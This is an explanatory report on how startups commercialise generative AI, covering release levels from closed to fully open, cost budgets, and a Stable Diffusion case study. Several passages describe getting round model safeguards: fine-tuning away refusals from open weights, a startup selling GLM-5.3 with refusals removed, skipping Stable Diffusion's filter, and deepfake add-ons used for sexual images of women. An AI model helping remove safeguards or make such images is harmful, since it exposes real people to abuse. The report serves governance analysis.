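# Rapid commercialisation of generative AI by startups, and the problem of governing it

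## What does it mean to release a generative model?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. Startups have brought much of it to the public. They can turn a demonstration into a product within months, and other companies can copy, adapt or match the product soon afterwards. Governments and the companies themselves have tried to set rules for this, but a rule is of little use unless somebody can still act on the model after its release. Whether that is possible depends on what the company released and to whom.

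A generative model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. During training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the main training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

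Fine-tuning trains a finished model's weights a little further on a smaller set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. It takes far less computing power than the original training, though often a lot of human work. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests, so anyone who has the weights can use the same technique to undo the refusals.

Running a model to produce an output from a request is called "inference", and it does not change the model's weights. Anyone with the weights, the software to run them and enough chips can do this without the developer's help or knowledge.

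The model is also only part of what most people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a product in which OpenAI combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing. Filters that catch harmful requests are often part of the product rather than the model, so a person who downloads a model's weights does not get those filters.

### Three kinds of startup

Some startups train their own models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, makes the Kimi series. It published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

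Others adapt an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. In February 2025, the search startup Perplexity further trained R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to answer questions on topics censored in China, and published the result as R1 1776. A startup that adapts a model this way avoids the enormous cost of the original training run, but its version inherits any flaws in the original.

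A startup can also build its product on another company's model through an API, an interface that lets the startup's software send requests to the model. The startup pays the other company for this use. Harvey, which sells an assistant for lawyers, started on OpenAI's models and added Anthropic's and Google's in 2025. Such a company does not need to own chips or train a model, but its supplier can change the model or cut off access.

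Some firms that began as startups are no longer small. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and its shares briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It has roughly 5,300 employees, according to Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026). Moonshot is smaller, but its July funding round valued it at US$35 billion (the larger figure in the ChinaTechNews.com headline is in Singapore dollars). Within days it was seeking more money, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026).

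### Six levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) examines systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 and finds a range of release practices between open and closed, which it sorts into six levels. People often argue about release as a choice between only those two options.

At the closed end, nobody outside the developer can use the model. Google presented its image generator Imagen this way. In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually and looks for misuse between steps. OpenAI, for example, released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first. Hosted access lets people use the model through an app or website while it stays on the developer's servers, as with the image generator Midjourney. API access lets other companies connect their software to the hosted model and sometimes fine-tune it.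 In a downloadable release, the developer publishes the weights but withholds other components, typically the training data. A fully open release includes every component. Solaiman's examples of this level come mostly from groups founded on openness, such as the research collective EleutherAI with its GPT-J model.

The practical difference between the levels lies in what a developer can do on the day it discovers a problem.

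| Level | Monitor use | Block a user | Fix a fault | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Yes, all use is in-house | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staged | Only while the model is hosted | Only while the model is hosted | In hosted copies and in later stages | Can cancel later stages, but cannot recall weights already out |
| Hosted | Yes | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
| API | Yes, though not what customers do with the output | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
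| Downloadable | No | Only before the download, and unreliably | Can publish a new version, which users may ignore | No |
| Fully open | No | No | Can publish a new version, which users may ignore | No |

Staged release fits awkwardly in this scheme because it describes the timing of a release rather than a form of access. At each stage of GPT-2's release, OpenAI put another set of weights on the internet. It could have stopped before releasing the largest version, but it could not have taken back the smaller ones.

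In the table, "unreliably" refers to gated downloads, where a developer gives the weights only to approved applicants. Solaiman points out that researchers share things within their circles, and that the developer cannot fully monitor whether they pass the weights on. She still counts gating as a useful barrier because it slows people down.

The middle of the table, where outsiders can use a model without possessing it, corresponds to what *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes as a general approach to deployment. Under this approach, the developer controls both what people may use the model for and whether they can modify it. Controlling modification matters because users could otherwise get around a rule against some use by altering or reverse-engineering the model. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers makes both kinds of control feasible.

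OpenAI's GPT-3 was the leading example at the time. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* explains that companies needed OpenAI's approval to build the model into their products, and that OpenAI prohibited certain applications, such as targeted political advertising. OpenAI could watch for violations and cut off violators. Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, they are already irreversible. A developer that still holds its model can restrict or withdraw it once the effects appear. Meta did something similar with Galactica, a language model it released with a public demo. It took the demo down within three days, after members of the public pointed out risks such as disinformation.

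Shevlane acknowledges that structured access has drawbacks. Outside researchers can send the model requests but cannot look inside it, which limits what they can learn about its safety. He suggests that developers let researchers run analyses remotely, or study versions saved at earlier points in training, without releasing the weights. He also notes that OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 to permit, and proposes that a neutral third party or eventually a government might take over some of those decisions. Solaiman similarly worries that closed models concentrate power in the few organisations rich enough to build them.

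A provider that controls a hosted model may still fail to prevent misuse. Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still get past the safeguards of current systems at a high rate. Monitoring API requests also has limits. A provider can see a request for a polite email to a bank customer, but it may have no way to tell whether the user works for the bank.

### Why published weights stay published

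A model's weights are computer files, and a copy works as well as the original. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the developer's servers or permission, on machines the developer cannot see.

Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where most people look for models, can delete a set of weights from their pages. Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual wrongdoers. It does not stop a determined person from finding a copy that someone else saved and uploaded again. Existing copies also make faults harder to fix. When the developer of a hosted model corrects a fault, every user gets the corrected version at once. The developer of a downloadable model can only publish an improved version and hope that people switch, and those who liked the fault have every reason to keep the old one.

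Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe open-weight release as a one-way step, because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again. Their account carries some weight because they are not opponents of openness: Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own GLM models, wrote it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They add that the problem can grow after the release. If one person removes the safeguards and uploads the altered model, many others can download it without knowing how to remove them.

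Publishing a model does not give everyone access to it, however. *Beyond Release* (2025), a follow-up by Solaiman and several co-authors, separates release from access, which also depends on whether people have the resources to run a system and find it usable and useful. The largest open-weight models need far more hardware than a home computer has, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Hardware costs limit access for now, but the published files will still be available if hardware gets cheaper.

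A model's weights can also leak or be stolen. In 2022, for example, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked before its staged release was complete. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of outright theft, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### Open-weight and open source

Journalists and companies often use "open source" for any model that people can download, but the term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose without asking permission. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially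 equivalent system. The data may stay private if the developer cannot lawfully share it, which some people find too lenient. In the Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds open models, counts the training data as part of open source.

A model can fall short of this standard if its developer withholds some components or if its licence restricts how people use it. DeepSeek publishes weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but does not publish the data others would need to rebuild the model. BLOOM, a language model by the research community BigScience, was released with its data and code, and Solaiman placed it at the fully open end of her scale. Bengio and colleagues put it one step lower because its licence forbids certain uses.

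The conditions vary. According to Lambert, companies that sell access to a running copy of Kimi K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot above a $20 million threshold, and very large products built on the model must display its name. Meta attaches an acceptable-use policy to its Llama models. Models that would count as open source in Lambert's sense, such as the OLMo series from the research institute Ai2, are less well known.

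These licences are probably a weak substitute for the control that a developer gives up by releasing the weights. A licence constrains an identifiable company with something to lose, but Solaiman observes that developers cannot fully monitor how people use downloaded models, and that suing is slow and expensive. Lambert notes that courts have not yet tested many of the terms.

### First release and later spread

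Each of these forms of release concerns one company and one model, but many models can share an ability, such as imitating a person's voice from a short recording. An ability is first publicly released on the day people outside the developer can use it, even if only through hosted access. It spreads later, when other developers train models that can do the same or fine-tune a published model until it can.

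The first company to develop an ability chooses when to release its model, and if it only hosts the model, it can withdraw it later. It has no such control over the ability's spread, because withdrawing its service doesn't affect competitors' models. If the company publishes the weights, release and spread nearly coincide, since other developers can start building on the ability that same day. If it keeps the weights private, some time passes before someone offers a downloadable model of equal ability. Researchers have tried to measure this interval, called the open-weight lag. A developer that can monitor, block, repair and withdraw its model has those powers over the ability itself only until another developer catches up.

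## Why can a startup go from demo to public release within months?

A company that wanted to sell a new kind of AI product once had to collect data, buy computers, train a model, write the software around it and find customers. These steps could take years. A startup today can skip some of them and shorten the rest, because it can use a model that someone else has trained, rent chips by the hour, let AI write much of the software and sell through a website. In the United States, it usually does not need permission to launch.

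### Ready-made models

Building on an API is the quickest way to start, and the founders can have a working demo the same day. Small volumes cost little. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6-sol, according to *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026). A token is a short piece of text, on average a bit less than an English word. At these prices, a request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 0.7 cents.

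A startup that chooses an open-weight model instead can run it itself or pay a hosting company to run it. Any host can offer the same model, so hosts compete on price. The researchers Nagle and Yue, whose work MIT Sloan describes, compare the result to a commodity market in which the software is essentially free and customers pay only for computing power. WaveSpeed, one such host, charges half a cent per image for Alibaba's open-weight model Z-Image-Turbo.

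In the developer survey behind Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. A startup can adapt and sell a new open-weight model within a month of its publication. Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that on 31 August 2026 the startup Abliteration began selling a version of GLM-5.3 with most of its refusals removed, in the same month that Z.ai had published the original open-weight model.

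### Cheap fine-tuning

A ready-made model may not do what a product needs. An online shop, for example, may want every picture in its own style. Fine-tuning can often fix this for a few dollars. Another hosting company, fal, charges $2.26 for 1,000 training steps on Z-Image-Turbo. Its service uses LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

More thorough fine-tuning is still affordable. *UniDG* (2026) describes fine-tuning an image model with 12 billion weights to generate pictures of defects. The training took about 984 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) over 133 hours, using at most eight chips at a time. At current rental prices, this would cost about $1,900, excluding preliminary and failed experiments.

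A startup can also launch with a model as it is and postpone the training until it has enough traffic to justify it. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares two ways to get better pictures from an image model. One is reinforcement learning, a form of fine-tuning in which an automatic score rewards the model for good images. The other is to generate 16 images for each request and keep the best, which needs no training and gives most of the improvement. Generating 16 images takes about 16 times as much computing per request, so after enough requests, training uses less computing overall. With an older training method that needs about 2,000 GPU-hours, that point comes after about 267,000 requests. With a newer method that needs about 90 hours on a faster chip, it comes after about 36,000.

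### Rented computing

Fine-tuning and running a model need specialised chips, which startups can rent by the hour. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the posted prices of 75 providers. In November 2026 the median hourly price was $3.92 for Nvidia's H100, $1.94 for the older A100 and $7.99 for the newer B200. Providers also sell "spot" capacity, which they can interrupt at any time, at a discount of a little under 50%.

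But this step has become harder over the past year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Chips rented without a contract were sold out, and half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none. The shortage has not ended. In early November Sarı could confirm that chips were available for only 30% of H100 listings, although stock may just have been missing from some of the others. A startup can probably still find eight chips for a week, but if it needs several hundred for months, it has to compete with the largest AI companies.

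### Software written by AI

To turn a model into a product, a startup also needs an interface, user accounts, billing and a database. Building these used to take a team of engineers months. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software on their own, now do much of this work.

*Inside the AI economy*, a 2026 talk by an executive of the online payments company Stripe, reports that the number of new iPhone apps was still falling in 2024, then jumped 24% in one month when coding agents arrived. People who build on platforms such as Replit and Vercel now take less than six weeks to get their first paying customer. The timing suggests that the agents caused the jump but does not prove it, and Stripe earns money when more companies start selling. However, the share of founders with a technical background rose by seven percentage points in a year, which is evidence against the idea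 that the growth comes entirely from amateurs making toy products.

Startups also wait longer to make their first hire. The average time has grown by almost half since 2019, according to data from the company Carta cited in Carey's *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025*. Carey, who works on Stripe's service for founding companies, thinks coding assistants are part of the reason.

### Distribution

A website is open to customers everywhere from its first day. Apple and Google review apps before listing them in their stores, but this usually takes days. Rork, a startup whose product builds apps and websites, had customers in 69 countries in its first month of taking payments through Stripe, and it earned $100,000 in five days after a post about it spread on X. Rork is an extreme case, but Stripe found that AI companies in 2025 typically sold in 42 countries within a year, compared with 25 for the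 fastest-growing software companies of a few years earlier.

Some administrative obstacles have also gone. A founder outside the US who set up an American company could wait up to five months for a tax number during tax season, and could not take payments through Stripe until it arrived. Carey reports that Stripe removed this wait in January 2025.

### Investor money and cloud credits

Investors pay for salaries and chips before a startup has any revenue. In 2025, they put $36 billion worldwide into "seed" rounds, the first substantial investment in a company. Startups also get free services. Stripe's founding package includes $50,000 worth of offers from partner companies, and the large cloud providers give promising AI startups credits that can exceed $100,000.

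Startups seem to need investment less for the first release than for what comes afterwards. Only 2.2% of the companies in Carey's data had raised money within three months of incorporating, down from 3.1% a year earlier, but startups were earning revenue sooner than before. A team that rents its model and has AI write its code can launch on savings. It needs investors when it wants to grow quickly or train its own model.

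### No approval before launch

A drug company must convince the US Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Developers of generative models face no equivalent requirement. As of September 2026, Wright found no federal policy that required developers to build particular safeguards into their models. The Trump administration had introduced a pre-release safety check in August, but it was voluntary, aimed at the largest American developers, and exempted open-source models.

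A startup can put a general chatbot or an image generator online on the day it works, and any investigation comes later. Some uses need clearance first. Software that diagnoses a disease, for instance, can count as a medical device.

### How fast running costs are falling

Mozilla calculates that the price of running a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months, or by a factor of about 3 per year on average. Business Standard (2026) gives the prices behind a slightly earlier version of this figure, which fell from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in mid-2026. The comparison with GPT-4 is slightly loose because the 45 months begin around the end of 2022 and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but measuring from that release would only raise the annual factor to about 3.2.

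In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate a much faster decline of five- to tenfold per year. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price of those tokens. They then estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and late 2025. Their benchmarks cover graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software engineering, but they had too little data on software engineering to be sure that costs fell there.

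Most of the gap probably arises because each measures a different level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving the highest scores on the science benchmark fell 31-fold per year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell 1.7-fold. GPT-4's level was remarkable in 2023 but is modest now, so a threefold decline is about what one would expect from their results.

Gundlach and colleagues also studied a shorter period than Mozilla did, and it includes the steep price cuts that Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models set off in 2024. Mozilla's period includes calmer stretches and ends just after August 2026, when DeepSeek raised its output prices to 2.3 to 4.6 times their previous level, the first rise in the list price of an open model.

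Newer models often "reason" at length before they answer, which uses more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues count these extra tokens, whereas a price per token doesn't reflect them. If both estimates had used prices per token, the gap between them would probably be even wider.

Mozilla's threefold figure is the better guide for a startup whose product works well enough with an older level of ability. But customers tend to want the newest models, and a startup that keeps upgrading to them may never see its bill go down. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a benchmark, regardless of the score, stayed flat or rose because newer models are larger and reason for longer.

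### How fast training costs are falling

The amount of computing needed to train a model of a given ability is falling as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines about 40 benchmarks into a single scale of ability and compares models' scores with the computing used to train them. It estimates that each year developers need only about a sixth as much computing to reach the same ability. At that rate, if chip prices stayed the same, matching a model that costs $1 million to train today would cost about $170,000 in a year and $28,000 in two.

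This estimate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the research and lists results from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold per year. The rate is hard to measure because companies often don't disclose how much computing they use for training, benchmarks quickly stop being useful, and the usual statistical models wrongly assume that every company has equally good methods. The article gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

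Companies that follow others may improve faster still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates progress of about 60-fold a year, based on which model reached each level of ability with the least computing so far. The estimate depends on how much weight each level is given, so it suggests only that the figure for followers could be high. A plausible reason is that a follower can train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, which kept 97% of the original's ability with 3% of the computing.

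Some small models now cost very little to train from scratch. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a language model with about two billion weights that a small laboratory trained for roughly $6,900 of computing. Engineers at Photoroom, a photo-editing startup, trained an image model in 24 hours for about $1,500 (*PRX Part 3*, 2026). They call it "clearly usable", but it sometimes gets textures and anatomy wrong. Better models cost more. Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) reports that training its six-billion-weight image model took 314,000 GPU-hours, or $628,000 at $2 an hour. Alibaba says the model rivals top commercial ones, so its cost is probably the most useful benchmark for a startup that wants a competitive model of its own.

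### A budget for a five-person startup

Suppose five people want to sell a tool that makes product photos for online shops. Each person costs the company about $125,000 a year, so the team costs about $12,000 a week. After launch, the tool has 250 customers who each make 400 images a month, or 100,000 images a month altogether. In Carey's data, startups won an average of 242 customers in their first six months. The three routes below use the rental prices in Sarı's index.

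The team needs six weeks to build the product on an API, in line with Stripe's figure for the time to a first paying customer. It uses Google's image model Nano Banana 2, which costs $0.067 per image at the default resolution, according to APIYI, a company that resells access to it. Ten thousand test images cost $670.

A team using an open-weight model first fine-tunes it five times, to allow for failures, each time as thoroughly as in *UniDG*. This takes four weeks and costs about $9,500 on rented A100s. Building the product takes another six weeks. The team then keeps two A100s running around the clock. At the speed measured in *UniDG*, about 12 seconds per image, one would be enough for average demand, and the second covers busy hours.

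If the team trains its own model, similar to Z-Image, it needs 314,000 GPU-hours. At the current H100 price of $3.92 an hour, these cost $1.23 million, about twice Alibaba's figure. The budget allows the same amount again for experiments, which may be too little, because most of the computing that OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). The schedule allows 12 weeks for collecting images, eight for experiments, eight for the main training run on 256 chips and six for the product.

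| Route | Time to release | Total cost to release | Computing and API costs to release | Monthly running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | 6 weeks | $73,000 | under $1,000 | $6,700 |
| Open-weight model | 10 weeks | $130,000 | $9,500 | $2,800 |
| Own model | 34 weeks | $2.9 million | $2.5 million | $2,800 |

Salaries make up more than 90% of the cost of the first two routes, so cheaper chips would hardly change either budget. Coding agents that save the team two weeks would cut the cost by $24,000.

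The open-weight route costs $57,000 more before launch and saves about $3,900 a month afterwards, so at this volume it takes more than a year to pay off. At a million images a month, the API would cost $67,000 and eight A100s about $11,300, so the company would recover the extra $57,000 in roughly a month. It therefore makes sense to launch on an API and switch to an open-weight model if the product succeeds.

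The figures for the third route are the least certain and probably too low. They exclude the cost of rights to training images, whereas Alibaba could draw on large internal collections. They also assume that five people can do the work and that someone will rent them 256 chips. A startup could train a smaller model instead. Photoroom's *We’re open-sourcing our text-to-image model and the process behind it* describes one with 1.3 billion weights that took less than ten days to train on 32 H200 chips, which would cost about $35,000 at current prices. The training run followed weeks of experiments, and Photoroom presented the model as a preview.

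### Why founders launch early

A startup could use the time it saves to test its product for longer. It has several reasons to launch instead.

Investors like to see revenue before they commit more money, and some now expect it almost at once, as the title of Walker's *2M ARR in Ten Days The New AI Standard VCs Demand* suggests. ARR, or annual recurring revenue, is the amount a company's current subscriptions would bring in over a year. Walker, who analyses startup data at Carta, thinks founders should not treat such numbers as the norm. The giant funds that chase the most extreme growth make up fewer than 5% of venture funds, and many of the others will back a slower-growing company with healthy margins.

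Users also provide data that a company cannot get from testing alone. They make requests that the developers did not think of, and their choices show which outputs are good. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has trained its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept and reject. A competitor that launches six months later starts without this data.

Fear of being overtaken also speeds up releases, even at the largest companies. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* recounts that OpenAI brought forward the launch of its image model GPT Image 1.5 in December 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to catch up with Google. A startup with a single product has more to lose from coming second. This pressure can also weaken a company's safety practices.

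Early launches have paid off for many startups, although the most famous growth figures are unreliable. *How VCs and founders use inflated 'ARR' to crown AI startups* (2026) describes a company that advertised an ARR of $50 million when the real figure, which its investors could see in its books, was $42 million. Some companies use ARR to mean "annualised run-rate revenue", which assumes that the income from one good month or quarter will continue all year. Investors do not necessarily audit the companies they back, according to Fortune (2025).

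Payment records are harder to inflate. Stripe processes payments for more than five million businesses, and those that joined in 2025 grew about 50% faster than those that joined in 2024. Twice as many reached $10 million in annual recurring revenue within three months of launch, though Stripe does not give the number. These figures cover all kinds of businesses, not just AI startups.

Carey's data on 23,000 companies founded through Stripe in 2025 are more informative about ordinary startups. One in five charged a customer within 30 days of incorporation, compared with 8% in 2020. Those that reached $100,000 in revenue within six months took 108 days on average, down from 121 the year before. Companies charged their first customers sooner partly because they no longer had to wait for tax numbers, but that cannot easily explain why the median company's revenue over its first six months rose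 by 39%. AI may explain part of the rise, since 42% of the founders said they were building AI startups, up from 15% in January 2023, but Carey does not report their revenue separately.

An older comparison by Stripe does single out AI companies, setting its 100 fastest-growing AI customers against 100 of the most promising software companies of 2018. The AI companies took a median of 11 months from their first sale to reach $1 million in annualised revenue, and the software companies took nearly 15, according to the summary in Wing VC's *AI growing faster than SaaS*. Both groups consist of exceptional companies, so the figures are weak evidence about typical startups. The very best seem to reach this early milestone a few months sooner than before, which is much less dramatic than $2 million in ten days.

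### What still slows companies down

Putting a demo online is easier than running a product that other businesses depend on. Mozilla's survey asked 1,411 developers about the obstacles they face:

| Obstacle | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance concerns | 26% |
| Ongoing maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
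| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Difficulty evaluating or comparing models | 18% |
| Difficulty fine-tuning or customising | 18% |
| Difficulty integrating into existing systems | 18% |
| Insufficient documentation | 17% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

Few developers complained that the models were not good enough. Problems with the work around the model were more common, and several only appear once real customers depend on the product. A demo with ten users needs little maintenance, and nobody asks where it stores their data, but a hospital or a bank will ask before it signs a contract, and answering can take months of audits and paperwork.

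These problems are worse for companies that run open models. Mozilla found that open models reach production, meaning regular use by real customers, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Larger companies got closed models into production more often than small ones did, but they did no better with open models, so Mozilla blames missing tools rather than small budgets. Providers of closed models also handle some compliance work for their customers, such as security audits and support for US health-privacy rules. Mozilla campaigns for open AI and has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses, so the gap is probably real.

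The survey covers developers at companies of all sizes, and startups may care less about some of these obstacles. A startup that sells to consumers can launch without a security audit or anyone assigned to maintenance. Compliance and evaluation slow down careful companies the most, because a company can launch without doing either.

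## What happened when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion?

In August 2022 the London startup Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download and run on an ordinary gaming computer. OpenAI was still admitting people to its competing model, DALL-E 2, from a waiting list. Stability had fewer than 100 employees and had not invented the method behind the model, yet within two months it had more than a million users and $101 million from investors. It later tried to move people to a more restricted version, but it could not recall the copies they had already downloaded.

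### Why the model fits on a home computer

The method came from a German university group. Diffusion models were powerful image generators, but they required a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) wanted to make them practical for people without a large computing budget.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, an algorithm adds random noise to a picture and the network predicts that noise. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over dozens or hundreds of steps, with the user's text guiding each step.

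Earlier diffusion models usually worked directly on pixels. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 numbers, and the network has to process all of them at every step. Most of this information is detail too fine for people to notice. Rombach and colleagues therefore first trained an autoencoder, a network with one half that compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers and another that turns the grid back into a picture that looks almost the same. The diffusion model works only on the grid (the "latent" space), and the autoencoder produces the full picture once at the end. In Stable Diffusion the grid is 64 by 64 with four values at each point, which makes 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth as many as in the picture.

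The researchers compared models that shrank each side of the picture by factors from 1 (no compression) to 32, training each on a single A100 chip. Factors between 4 and 16 worked best. Models with little compression learned slowly, and at a factor of 32 the pictures soon stopped improving because the autoencoder had discarded too much information. In a test on filling in missing parts of pictures, the compressed models were at least 2.7 times as fast as the pixel model and produced better images.

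To run Stable Diffusion, a graphics card has to hold the model's weights, a file of about 4.2 gigabytes, and the intermediate results of each step. Compressing the image to a small grid makes the intermediate results take up much less memory, though it does not shrink the weights. At its public release the model needed 6.9 gigabytes in total, and many gaming cards had 8 or more.

### Who did the work and who paid for it

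Robin Rombach, of the university group, and Patrick Esser, a co-author at the startup Runway, led the development of Stable Diffusion. Public grants in Germany had supported their earlier research. Stability mainly contributed computing power. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund analyst, at first financed the company with his own money, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) recounts that he agreed to give Rombach and a colleague access to a cluster of chips that Amazon provided to Stability.

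Stable Diffusion's training images came from LAION, a German non-profit that had collected 5.85 billion links to captioned images on the web. Stability had also lent LAION computing power.

The training run used 256 A100 chips for a little over three weeks, or about 150,000 chip-hours in total. Mostaque put the market price at $600,000, according to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, reports a figure of about $300,000, also from Mostaque. A discount on the chips could explain the difference. Neither figure seems to include salaries or earlier research. By May 2023 the startup Mosaic had trained a similar model from scratch for under $50,000.

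### From 1,000 researchers to everyone in twelve days

Stability AI first tested the model on the chat platform Discord, where more than 10,000 people were making 1.7 million images a day, according to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. It offered the weights to about 1,000 researchers on 10 August 2022 and made them public on 22 August.

Stability AI's release was nominally staged, since researchers got the model before the public did. But they had it for only twelve days, which left little time to find problems and even less to fix them. OpenAI, by comparison, staged its release of GPT-2 over nine months. The researchers' copies of Stable Diffusion also leaked before the twelve days were over.

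On the day of the public release, Stability also promoted DreamStudio, a website where people could use the model without downloading it. By mid-October DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users, who had made 170 million images, and people had downloaded the model more than 200,000 times. Stability announced its $101 million funding round that month. The company needed the money because its operations and cloud computing had cost more than $50 million, according to Business Insider. Stability repeated that figure on its own website.

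### A licence and a filter

Stability relied on two safeguards for the downloadable model. The first was its licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which allows commercial use but forbids certain purposes. *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022) lists breaking the law, generating false information and giving medical advice among them. SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide* explains that anyone who distributes an altered version must keep the same prohibitions. The second safeguard was a filter that checks each finished picture and removes unwanted ones, mainly sexual images.

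Neither the filter nor the licence could stop someone from misusing the model at home. The filter is separate software that runs after the model, so a user who has the code can skip it. In its *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI told users that they could readily adjust the filter's settings. The licence still applies to home users, but Stability cannot see what their computers generate. On DreamStudio, where it could see requests, the company blocked prompts for sexual or violent images.

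Rombach and Esser were more cautious than the company was in its announcements. In CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, they described the model as intended for research only and "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms and considerations", citing adult material in the training data. Product developers could heed this warning by adding safeguards, as Stability did on DreamStudio, but nothing forced them to.

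### What people made with it

Within a week, programmers had written a graphical interface for the model, published instructions for running it on a Mac and demonstrated a plugin for Photoshop. Willison was especially impressed by a feature that turns a crude drawing into a detailed picture with the same layout. He had tried to control the composition of DALL-E images with words alone and found it impossible.

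Adapting the model was also cheap. *Fine-tuning stable diffusion models*, by Balaban, Li and Pinkney, describes a version that draws creatures in the style of Pokémon. That version cost $10 to train and produced millions of images.

Scientists used the weights for work they could not have done through a website. *SDXL* (2023), Stability's paper on a later version, cites several examples. Takagi and Nishimoto translated brain scans of people looking at photographs into the model's compressed representation, which the model turned into pictures resembling what the people had seen. Another group developed ControlNet, which lets an artist fix the outlines of a picture or the pose of a figure. Both projects needed access to the model's internals, which users of DALL-E 2 did not have.

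It is harder to say how many people benefited. Stability AI's *Celebrating one year(ish) of Stable Diffusion* reports more than 10 million users after two months. DreamStudio and the downloads together account for fewer than two million, so if that figure is right, most of the others must have used the model through other companies' apps. Even the lower number is large for a model that had been public for eight weeks, and the research examples do not depend on the user count.

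### Sexual images and child abuse material

Rombach and colleagues warned in their original paper that cheaper image generation would make deepfakes easier, and that deepfakes disproportionately affect women. Four days before the public release, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported a controversy over the model's lack of filters against fake images of public figures. Users of a leaked copy were soon making nude pictures of celebrities.

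Fine-tuning extended this to people who are not famous. With about 20 photographs of someone, a user can train a small set of additional weights that makes the model reproduce that person's face and body. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted nearly 35,000 such sets available to download, built on Stable Diffusion and a newer open-weight model, Flux. People had downloaded the sets almost 15 million times, and about 96% of the sets depicted women. Many were openly meant for making sexual images, though not every download led to one.

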